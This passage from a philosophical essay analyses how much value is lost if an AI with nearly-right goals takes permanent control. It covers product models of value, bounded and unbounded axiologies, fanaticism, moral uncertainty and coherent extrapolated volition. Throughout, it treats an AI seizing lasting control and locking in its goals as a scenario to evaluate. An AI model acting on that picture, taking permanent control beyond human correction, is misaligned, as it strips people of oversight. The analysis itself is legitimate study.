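t × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln(1/t)

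At t = 0.24, roughly 1.6% of futures are mostly-great. But elsewhere the paper defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which has a value of 0.64 in this model. With that ceiling, the share falls to 0.6%, which makes the model fussy by the paper's 1% threshold. With the earlier ceiling, it narrowly misses that threshold.

The table shows what happens when we change the assumptions. Each row uses its own 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future.

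| Model | Average share of best feasible value | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Product of 5 independent scores from 0 to 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Product of 13 independent scores from 0 to 1 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Product of 5 scores from 0 to 1 that are always equal | 17% | 13% |
| Product of 5 independent scores from 0.8 to 1 | 64% | 95% |
| Product of 13 independent scores from 0.8 to 1 | 46% | 30% |
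| Average of 5 independent scores from 0 to 1 | 55% | 62% |

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that any score is equally likely. This gives every issue a one-in-ten chance of a score below 0.1, as if society settled each one at random. If the scores instead lie between 0.8 and 1, and so average 0.9, nearly all futures are mostly-great with five issues, but fewer than a third are with 13, the number on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list.

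An average score of 0.9 isn't reassuring by itself. If each issue scores 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, a future with 13 issues is worthless 75% of the time.

A nearly-right AI wouldn't draw its scores at random, so these percentages don't give the chance that its future would be good. The model is more useful for comparing kinds of error. If an AI scores 0.9 on each of five issues, the product is 0.59. If it scores 1 on four issues and 0.03 on the fifth, the product is only 0.03, although its average score is 0.81. If value is a product, we should worry much more about an AI's worst mistake than about its average accuracy.

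#### Should we multiply at all?

If we average the scores instead of multiplying them, most futures are mostly-great even when every score is random. So the argument works only if there is some reason to multiply the scores.

Forethought offers two comparisons, one with wealth and one with wellbeing. People's wealth is distributed roughly as if it were the product of several factors, and those who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most of them. Similarly, someone whose life is going very well except for severe depression or chronic pain might have a level of wellbeing much closer to an average person's than to that of someone for whom everything is going well.

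The comparison with wealth is about how people get something useful, which tells us little about how things that are good in themselves combine. The chronic pain example is more relevant, but an additive model can also explain it if freedom from pain has a large weight. To tell the two models apart, we would have to ask whether a close friendship is worth less to someone in pain. If value is a product, a friendship adds much less to a life that is otherwise going badly, but many people would say it adds just as much, or more.

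Multiplying is more convincing for some pairs of goods than for others. If total wellbeing is what matters, population size and average wellbeing multiply, but it is less clear that equality and variety do. The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative.

#### Correlated scores and the number of factors

The average product also depends on how correlated the scores are. If all five scores are always equal, it rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though each score's own average is unchanged. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill concludes that one decision-maker who settles every issue could be better than many who settle them separately, even if that decision-maker does slightly worse on each issue. We would then have some chance of getting everything right, instead of being nearly certain to get a few things wrong.

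An AI in permanent control would be a decision-maker of this kind. If its mistakes tended to occur together, because its training either worked well or didn't, it would be more likely to produce an excellent future than an AI whose mistakes were independent. MacAskill doesn't think this justifies seizing power. He warns that people should doubt both their own nobility and their ability to identify responsible people.

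Carl Shulman objects to the model in a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary. If value is the product of very many factors, a future starts with almost none of the possible value, and fixing one or two factors still leaves it with almost none. For example, a tenfold improvement from a ten-billionth of the maximum to a billionth hardly matters. Shulman therefore thinks we should care more about worlds where things tend to go right, and about preventing disruptions there, such as a permanent dictatorship by a human or an AI with strange whims.

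MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. He agrees if there are 100, but he isn't so sure if there are five, because some societies may already have got every factor right except one. If four factors score 1 and the fifth scores 0.1, fixing the fifth increases the future's value tenfold, to the maximum.

Another commenter asks whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, and in the product model it can. With 13 random scores, a future at the 99.99th percentile, the "best feasible" one, has a product of only 0.027, so a perfect future would be worth about 37 times as much. A future in which an AI scored 0.9 on all 13 would be worth about nine times as much as the "best feasible" one. The 99.99th percentile is this low because the scores are drawn at random, and a being that was trying to do well could far exceed it.

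### How much better the best uses of resources might be

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument is about efficiency. Suppose the value of a future is the sum of what each part contributes. Some arrangement of matter and energy must then produce more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet, or it might be a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If very few other uses of resources are even half as efficient, a mostly-great future must devote most of its resources to almost exactly the right thing.

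*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, calls this hypothetical best product "valorium". The value of a future shaped by a nearly-right AI depends heavily on how much more efficient valorium is than the alternatives. Suppose an AI fills every galaxy with happy minds of a slightly wrong design. That future is worth 0.8 if the minds are 80% as efficient as valorium, but only 0.001 if they are a thousandth as efficient.

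#### Evidence from experience

The evidence that the best is so much better than everything else comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss his epilepsy brought. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both of exaggerating, but they wonder what minds quite unlike ours might feel. They also point out that wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes have fat tails, meaning that a few cases are far larger than the rest.

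In a preliminary survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If intensity followed an exponential distribution, where large values become rare fairly quickly, only about 0.2% of people with a thousand experiences each would have a top one at least twice as intense as the next. But people have no practice in saying how many times more intense one feeling is than another. And a factor of two between someone's two strongest experiences is far smaller than a factor of a thousand between valorium and an ordinary good use of resources.

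Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, gives some evidence on the other side. Under a Weber–Fechner law, a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so multiplying the stimulus by ten always adds the same amount to the sensation. Our perceptions of light, sound and weight roughly follow this law, and some signs suggest that pleasant feelings do too. That would make extreme pleasures hard to produce by adding more of whatever causes them.

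MacAskill and Assadi think both sets of evidence could be right. Pleasure might level off within each kind of experience while some kinds are vastly better than others. Holding a newborn may be many times better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

MacAskill and Assadi also try a thought experiment. You choose between ten years that are all as good as the best experiences of your life, and three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years that are neutral on balance. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so if the best possible experience were several thousand times better than your own best, you should take the three days. They find the ten years better, or at least not clearly worse, which suggests that by our present preferences the best possible experience isn't thousands of times better.

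They admit that we may lack imagination. We didn't evolve to be happy, and evolution favored stronger pain than joy because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other minds might be capable of joys as intense as our worst pains. If value includes more than experience, the question is even harder, since it isn't obvious how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

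#### From possible uses to likely ones

The 2026 essay seems to weaken one of the reasons given in the 2025 essay. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the vast majority of possible uses of resources seem to have essentially no value. MacAskill and Assadi agree, but they deny that the same follows for likely uses, just as General Motors makes working cars even though almost all ways of arranging metal fail to produce one.

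"Extremity of the best" is a claim about the uses of resources that have positive value and that future civilisations might really choose. The claim is that, leaving out the uses near the top, the rest are on average less than a thousandth as efficient as those at the very top. A nearly-right AI would choose from an even narrower range, since it would be trying to make something we value. Its near misses could be far better than a typical use of resources, or just as worthless.

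Forethought's essay also argues that even if we are unsure whether efficiency has a fat tail, our expectations should have one, because the extreme possibilities dominate the average. *Beyond Existential Risk* shows why this argument is unreliable. Suppose we give equal chances to two theories, one on which valorium is twice as good as the happy minds our AI makes, and one on which it is a thousand times as good.

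The result depends on how we average the two theories. If we give valorium a value of 1 on both, the AI's future is worth 0.5 on one and 0.001 on the other, or about 0.25 on average. If we instead give the happy minds a value of 1 on both, valorium is worth 2 on one and 1,000 on the other, or 501 on average, so the AI's future achieves only 0.2% of the expected maximum. Our beliefs are the same in both cases, so the pessimistic answer comes from choosing to give the happy minds the same value on both theories.

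That choice also lets increasingly unlikely theories dominate the average. If a theory with a ratio of a thousand can do so, so can a less likely one with a ratio of a hundred thousand, and then one with a ratio of ten billion. Unless our confidence falls as fast as the ratios rise, the average has no limit. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic about extremity of the best. This is more cautious than the 2025 essay, which called a fat tail likely and this part of the argument fairly robust.

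### Aiming at a narrow target

Even if great futures are a narrow target, we might still hit it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. So the narrow-target argument is about futures that nobody steers towards the best outcome. Whether an AI with a slightly wrong aim would do better than no aim depends on which issues it gets wrong and how quickly value falls with distance from the target.

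A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* doubts that any of this matters for what we should do now. The commenter says we should solve alignment and put well-intentioned people in charge, who can then take as long as they need to work out which future is best. That may be good advice, but it assumes those people will have time before an AI's goals become permanent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a great future to sailing to a remote island. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a forum question-and-answer session with Moorhouse, one reader asks why we should aim at a target that we will probably miss. The reader instead compares society to a ship already sailing through better and worse waters, and would rather improve the ship so that it reliably finds better ones. It might never reach the island, but it could end up somewhere very good.

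Moorhouse accepts much of this. He agrees that the island analogy wrongly suggests a small region of success surrounded by failure. He also doesn't think we should do whatever gives the highest chance of a great future, such as putting all power in a few hands and hoping it turns out well. He hopes that aiming high and making steady improvements will usually recommend the same actions. The reader points out that they sometimes won't, because the nearest good future may lie in the opposite direction from the best one.

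Permanent goals make the reader's approach harder to follow, since a ship that can't change course can't keep looking for better waters.

Moorhouse also warns in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* about a "missing mood" in how he and MacAskill score futures. Even our world with all its pain removed might score close to zero, even though its joy, freedom and discovery would still be real.

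## How bounded and unbounded views of value change the loss

Whether a joyful and free world could score close to zero depends largely on how value grows with size. We can see how much by valuing one flawed future in several ways. Suppose an AI in permanent control runs the solar system as a common-sense utopia. Its goal is right about everything near the Sun but gives no value to anything further away. So it leaves the rest of the cosmos unused and lets nobody else use it, a mistake the inhabitants would probably never notice.

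### Value in proportion to resources

On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is roughly linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. Even a perfect society spread across the whole Milky Way would then achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming that nobody else would put the other galaxies to very good use.

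The AI's utopia occupies one star system out of about 10^22, so it is worth at most about 1/10^22 as much as the best feasible future. On this view, a one-in-a-billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is ten trillion times better than a guarantee of the utopia.

The utopia also does poorly on other views without a ceiling. If value grew faster than resources, the utopia would be worth even less, and we might have to accept a high risk of extinction for the chance of settling space slightly sooner. If value grew more slowly but without limit, we would still have to give up wonderful futures for tiny chances of enormous ones. A classical utilitarian might also care most about the chance of producing infinite value. Extra resources would then matter less and less, because a civilisation would try the most promising methods first. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point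 out that infinite value is also a very specific goal, and an AI content with one solar system would probably never pursue it.

### Value with a ceiling

On a bounded view, total value can't exceed some limit. Let x be the amount of good in a future, measured so that the AI's utopia has x = 1. A simple curve with a ceiling of 1 is:

f(x) = x / (x + 0.25)

The utopia scores 0.8. Two of them would score 0.89, ten would score 0.98, and 10^22 would score almost exactly 1. So the AI has lost only a fifth of the possible value, even though it has wasted nearly all the resources within reach.

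A ceiling also makes inefficiency matter much less. With this curve, an AI that filled every galaxy with happy minds a thousandth as efficient as the best possible ones would score almost 1, because a thousandth of 10^22 is still an enormous amount of good.

The most direct argument for a ceiling on value is that most people would choose a common-sense utopia over a gamble on something better. MacAskill and finm offer a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 10% chance of a best-case future, with extinction in a few hundred years otherwise. They say that intuition strongly favours the utopia, which would make it worth more than 0.1. The judgement in *Beyond Existential Risk* about a 99.9% risk of extinction sets a minimum of only 0.001, but that is still 10^19 times what a linear view allows. Neither judgement shows that the utopia is worth 0.8, or even 0.5, but anyone who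 shares either has to give up the linear view or explain the judgement away.

#### Tiny chances of enormous value

A ceiling also avoids fanaticism, the willingness to give up any sure good for a minute chance of a vastly greater one. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works 99.9% of the time. This trade looks good, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

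Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about the value of risky prospects must do one of three unattractive things. It can be reckless, which means always accepting a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a much larger prize, however small the chance becomes. It can be timid, which means sometimes refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it can allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Someone who maximises expected value is timid if the value they assign to outcomes has an upper limit, and reckless if it doesn't. For example, if the limit is 1 and the current prize is already worth 0.999, a trade that cuts the chance of winning by another thousandth can't be an improvement, however large the new prize is.

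The St Petersburg game raises a similar problem. A ticket gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares the ticket with a guaranteed 100 units. The ticket has the higher expected value, although it gives more than 100 only one time in 64.

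The game also leads to a logical oddity when two people hold separate tickets for it. Whatever the first ticket pays, the prize is finite, so its owner would rather have the second ticket, which is still unplayed and has infinite expected value. The second ticket is therefore better than every possible result of the first, even though the two tickets are equally good before either is played. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory, even one that doesn't use expected values, has to give up at least one very plausible principle about which prospects are better.

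They also describe a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If its people were reckless, they would probably still spend almost everything on searching for infinite value and very little on the utopia they could have had. An AI with permanent control and a reckless goal might do the same.

#### What a ceiling costs

A ceiling on value also leads to strange results. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the ceiling. One coin toss gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The person would have to prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years.

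A ceiling on value doesn't rule out every long shot either. In another case from Beckstead and Thomas, historians in a utopia are nearly certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, the world is already close to the ceiling, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could therefore be better to choose a benefit that reaches only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

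We could avoid fanaticism without a ceiling by giving up expected value instead. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes to rule out an option only if it is stochastically dominated, meaning that another option gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. The St Petersburg ticket and the guaranteed 100 units would then both be permissible. Someone who accepted this rule could still think that value is linear, but could no longer use gambles to put a number on what the AI's utopia has lost.

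### Whose ceiling?

The formula above leaves out any good that exists beyond humanity's reach. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, we have to include that good. Let B be the amount of good that exists elsewhere regardless of what humanity does. A future that adds x to B is worth f(B + x) − f(B).

Suppose B is 10^30, because there are a great many flourishing alien civilisations. The AI's utopia adds 1 and the best feasible future adds 10^22. Both are so small compared with B that the curve is almost a straight line between them. The ceiling therefore barely affects the comparison, and the utopia is again worth only about one part in 10^22 of the best feasible future.

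Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results for theories on which the value of the world isn't a sum. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average welfare. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1 each, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, raising them is better according to average utilitarianism, however many people we could add.

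Suppose there are also 100 trillion other beings whom we can't affect, with an average welfare of 0. Adding 100 billion new people now raises the average about 15 times as much as improving the lives of the original 10 billion. A total utilitarian would get almost exactly the same ratio.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is much larger than the present human population, partly because there are so many other animals. This may be enough to change comparisons involving people alive today, but not to make a civilisation of 10^22 stars look small. For that, Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on the universe being far larger than the part we can observe, and therefore very likely to contain a vast number of alien civilisations. If we are alone, an upper bound on the total value of the universe is effectively an upper bound on the value of our own civilisation.

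The argument also depends on the shape of the curve. The formula 1 − 0.2^x also gives the utopia a value of 0.8, but it approaches the ceiling much faster. A large background then shrinks the value of everything humanity might add by the same factor, so the utopia is still worth 0.8 of the best feasible future. The tanh function, which *Beyond Existential Risk* uses as an example, behaves in much the same way if it bends at the scale of a solar system. But these curves have an alarming effect on bad futures. For example, 1 − 0.2^x gives a future with x = −10, or ten utopias' worth of misery, a value of about −9.8 million.

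A ceiling on the universe's total value also makes the importance of our actions depend on distant events, which is hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas think it's implausible that improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. Putting the ceiling on the difference humanity makes avoids this problem. But that ceiling must be fairly low, because if it takes billions of galaxies to get near it, one solar system is again worth next to nothing.

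### Adding up the good and the bad

Real futures contain bad things as well as good ones, and a low ceiling can apply to them in two ways. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of each would cancel out on a linear view. We could apply the curve to each and then subtract:

separate summing: f(g) − f(b)

Or we could subtract first and then apply the curve to whatever is left:

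joint summing: f(g − b)

If the bad outweighs the good, joint summing gives −f(b − g).

Separate summing and joint summing can rank futures in opposite orders. Suppose humanity can produce either 10 units of good with 1 unit of bad, or 5 units of good with no bad. Separate summing scores the good and the bad separately and then subtracts, so the first future scores 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, far below the second future's 0.95. Joint summing subtracts the bad from the good before scoring, so the first future scores f(9) = 0.97, slightly above the second future's 0.95.

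#### One part in 10^22

Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate summing more natural, but it has a startling consequence for a large civilisation. Suppose common-sense utopia counts as mostly-great, so f(1) is at least 0.5. A civilisation settles all 10^22 star systems and makes nearly perfect use of them, but one part in 10^22 of its resources goes towards something bad. The bad things add up to a single star system's worth, so b = 1. Therefore:

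f(g) ≤ 1, because 1 is the ceiling

f(b) = f(1) ≥ 0.5, because bads follow the same curve as goods

f(g) − f(b) ≤ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

So the civilisation is not mostly-great. If f(1) is 0.8, it scores only 0.2. That fraction, one part in 10^22, of the world's $400 trillion of wealth is about four millionths of a cent.

The AI that never left the solar system does much better by this standard. Its utopia scores 0.8 with nothing bad in it and 0.76 with a hundredth of a unit of bad. With a low ceiling and separate summing, expanding into space can raise the score by at most 0.2 and could lower it by far more. The table compares the AI's utopia with two much larger civilisations.

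| View | Utopia around one star | All reachable stars, one star system's worth of bad | All reachable stars, a tenth bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 10^−22 | almost 1 | 0.8 |
| Ceiling on the whole universe, large background | about 10^−22 | almost 1 | 0.8 |
| Low ceiling on humanity's part, separate summing | 0.8 | 0.2 | about 0 |
| Low ceiling on humanity's part, joint summing | 0.8 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

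The second row uses the curve x / (x + 0.25). Only joint summing with a low ceiling is easygoing about all three futures.

#### Is there a floor as well?

In these formulas, badness levels off just as goodness does, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it should. Suppose a world contains 100 star systems of misery and nothing good. If good and bad are summed separately, creating another million star systems of misery would improve this world if it also produced a hundredth of a utopia, because the extra misery subtracts about 0.002 and the extra good adds about 0.04.

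*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which the solar system is about to fill with beings who lead very long lives of excruciating suffering. Somebody can use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before that happens or make the suffering population ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If badness instead follows the curve f, a chance of about 18% is enough.

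Most people will find 18% much too low. But if badness is unbounded, separate summing becomes even stricter, because bad things can then outweigh any amount of good.

### The trouble with the easygoing view

Joint summing with a low ceiling agrees with the common judgement about utopia and tolerates a fair amount of imperfection, but it also allows tiny changes to matter far too much. A future with a million galaxies of terrible lives, and just enough galaxies of good lives to bring the total to zero, has the same value as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises that value to 0.8, which makes the future mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this scale-tipping. It seems wrong that one more solar system could make so much difference when a million galaxies of misery remain.

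Another problem comes from judging only the difference humanity makes. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, illustrate it with a coin toss, which we can restate in utopias. If the coin lands heads, aliens will create one utopia whatever we do, and if it lands tails, they will create none. We have two options:

| Option | We add on heads | We add on tails | World total on heads | World total on tails |
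|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Option A gives the world an equal chance of ending up with one utopia or two, and option B gives it an equal chance of one or three. Option B stochastically dominates option A, so anyone who wants the world to go well should prefer it. But if the value of our own contribution has a low ceiling, option A is worth 0.8 for certain, while option B is worth half of f(3), or 0.46. Option A would still be worth more if option B added a billion utopias on tails, because option B's value can't exceed half of the ceiling, which is 0.5.

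Greaves and colleagues also show that people who avoid risk in the difference they make can do worse together. Two people each choose between saving two lives for certain, while causing a small harm, and a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. The two people save four lives in total whether both gamble or both choose the certain option, but the certain option does the harm twice and gambling does none. Two civilisations could make the same mistake if each judged only its own contribution.

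The most disturbing objection is that an easygoing view may favour extinction. If goodness has a low upper limit and badness has no limit, the worst feasible future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that humanity's survival would then have negative expected value if the chance of someone deliberately using the whole cosmos to create suffering were more than about one in 10^22. It is hard to be confident enough about anything to rule out a chance that small. The conclusion might not follow if aliens would settle this part of the cosmos in humanity's place and were even more likely to do something terrible with it.

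Adding a floor weakens the case for extinction, but it means accepting enormous increases in suffering for small chances of something good. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be correct. Their case against this kind of bounded view is strong, but the linear view also has very implausible consequences, and it would be odd to ignore them. Beckstead and Thomas call both timidity and recklessness unpalatable and don't choose between them.

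### Averaging over the views

If we don't know which view is right, we might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal credence to three utilitarian views. Two have a ceiling. One of these also has a floor, while the other has no floor and sums goods and bads jointly.

| Future | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
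| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.533. The 0.0001 is illustrative and far too high for a single solar system, but replacing it with 10^−22 hardly changes the average.

Averaging the three views gives a loss of a little under half, but only if the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three. As with the two theories about how efficient valorium is, the result depends on the common scale we choose, and the views themselves give us no basis for choosing one.

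Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this matters with a choice between two options.

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

We can calculate each option's average value across the views from the values above, counting the near-best future as a best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst feasible one. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on every view, the safety-focused option averages 0.53 and the upside-focused option averages −333. Nearly all of the −333 comes from the view with a ceiling and no floor, where a 10% chance of dystopia is multiplied by −10,000.

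If the views instead agree on the gap between extinction and the worst feasible future, we have to divide every value on the view without a floor by 10,000. That view then has little influence on the result.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest comparing the views in pairs. Suffering counts the same on the view with no ceiling or floor as on the view with only a ceiling, so the worst future should be worth −10,000 on both. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the view with no ceiling or floor. Good futures have the same value on both views with a ceiling, so we leave those values unchanged. The table gives the results, including the share of the best feasible value that the AI's utopia would achieve.

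| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option | Utopia's share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | 0.53 | −333 | Safety | 53% |
| Extinction to worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside | 40% |
| Comparison in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | Upside | 0.03% |

Each row uses different units, so values can be compared only within a row. Our credences are the same throughout, but the utopia's loss ranges from 47% to 99.97%.

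#### Which scale is fairest?

When a scale depends on the best or worst feasible future, discoveries about the size of the universe can change how much influence each view of value has. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this made the best feasible future a billion times better. If we still assign that future a value of 1, the value of anything of a fixed size falls to a billionth of what it was on the linear view, but hardly changes on the bounded views. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that the linear view would lose nearly all its influence over ordinary choices because the universe turned out to be big.

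Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to give every view the same variance of value across some fixed range of possible outcomes. By their calculations, the two options are then nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. Under both this method and pairwise comparison, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view. They therefore think that uncertainty should make us fussier about which futures count as good.

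They also mention the reply that someone with an unbounded view, before learning what the world was like, would most want influence in worlds where far more value was possible than in ours, perhaps even an infinite amount. If the holders of each view got a fair share of influence across all the possible worlds, those with the unbounded view would use most of their share elsewhere and have little influence in this one.

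Beckstead and Thomas raise a more general problem with averaging. Suppose our preferences maximise an expected utility u, that each view we take seriously has a utility function of its own, and that we prefer whatever all of these views prefer. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that u is a weighted sum:

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Because all the weights are positive, the sum has no upper limit if even one of the utilities has none. So a person who is 99% confident that value has an upper limit, and gives the other 1% to a linear view, must still be willing to trade a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of a large enough amount of value. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that we might take this as a reason not to handle moral uncertainty with a weighted sum. One alternative is to follow the view we find most likely.

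*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares several rules and finds that under averaging, theories we think very unlikely can dominate the result. Discarding the most extreme evaluations before averaging helps somewhat, and choosing the option with the highest median evaluation avoids the problem completely.

For the two options above, the median rule favours safety by 0.77 to 0.60 if we scale the views so that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same in each. It gives the same result when we compare the options in pairs, where averaging strongly favoured the upside. But if we instead equalise the gap between extinction and the worst future, the median rule favours the upside by 0.60 to 0.05. The rule limits the influence of extreme views, but we still have to choose a scale before using it.

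## Whether nearly-right goals would be corrected by reflection

We wouldn't need to choose between these views of value before a lock-in if whatever took permanent control kept trying to find out which was right. So far, we have assumed that the AI's goal stays exactly as wrong as it was when it became permanent. But if what becomes permanent includes a wish to find out what is good, the AI could notice and correct its mistakes, bringing a nearly right goal closer to the true one.

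In a long future, early mistakes would then lose only a small share of the total value. Suppose an AI loses 90% of the possible value in its first century, and the loss halves every century after that. Its losses add up to 1.8 centuries' worth of value. If the future lasts a million centuries, and every century has the same possible value, that is less than two millionths of the total. An AI that started with the same goal and never improved it would lose 90% of the total.

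Bostrom once wrote, according to *Beyond Existential Risk*, that many civilisations might approach the best possible course over time if they were good enough to begin with. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean, for example, that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. They compare the idea to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets the rest escape, so that none stay in between.

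The pull might lead somewhere worthless, though. In *Attractors and Values*, an early mailing-list post, Bostrom (1997) imagined that every civilisation like ours ends up with one of two religions, each zealous and adaptable enough to take over completely. The winning religion's followers then fill the cosmos with whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges spinning trillions of inscriptions in praise of their god. Civilisations with the same religion end up almost identical, but this similarity is not evidence that the outcome is good.

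MacAskill and Assadi ask us to imagine an immortal dictator with all the power in the world. The outcome would depend mainly on what the dictator wanted, and they see no reason why the dictator would inevitably discover what is valuable and promote it. An AI in permanent control would be in much the same position, so the goals its makers fixed would matter a great deal.

### What becomes permanent

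The most rigid choice is to give an AI a fixed verdict about what is good. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and telling it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. They could have done better by giving it a method for working out what is good. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million can still agree on how to weigh the evidence. Both would prefer an AI that weighed the evidence that way to one with the other's number built in.

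The best-known method of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the aim of a superintelligence. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew. Yudkowsky's AI would extend this reasoning to all of humanity, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.

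That would be easy for Fred's boxes and very hard for most other questions. If Fred comes from a society that has never heard of computers, the version of him who could say how to design an AI would need years of education, and different educations would produce different answers. So the AI also has to estimate how far it can trust each extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky suggests three measures:

- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is.
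- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person's present self.

The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes are predictable, consistent and in strong agreement, and leaves options open where they diverge. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks the AI probably shouldn't urge cheesecake on us now, but it should stop us from destroying all of it.

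This caution limits both the harm a mistake can do and the good the AI can do. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but they wouldn't agree on the best pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. On an easygoing view, that sort of agreement might secure most of the possible value, but on a linear view, nearly all the value depends on how billions of distant galaxies are used, and people might disagree about that as much as they do about pizza toppings.

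The method itself could also be only nearly right, because an AI might extrapolate people's wishes with a slightly wrong idea of what counts as knowing more or being a better person. Arbital describes the proposal as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to shut down or call a programmer if humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, but after lock-in there may be no programmer with the power to help.

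Developers could fix even less and give the AI only an openness to revising its views. But not every revision is an improvement. Arbital mentions a civilisation that accidentally reduces itself to permanent bliss while trying to modify its members' brains, and Forethought worries about ideas so catchy that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and stops listening to anything else. To resist such ideas, the AI needs some standard for telling a good argument from mere influence, and that standard is a method too, even if nobody wrote it down. Yudkowsky proposes letting the method rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated people would want that.

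### Wanting to know what is good

Reflection would correct an AI's nearly-right goals only if the AI is motivated to find out what is good, reaches the right answer, and acts on it.

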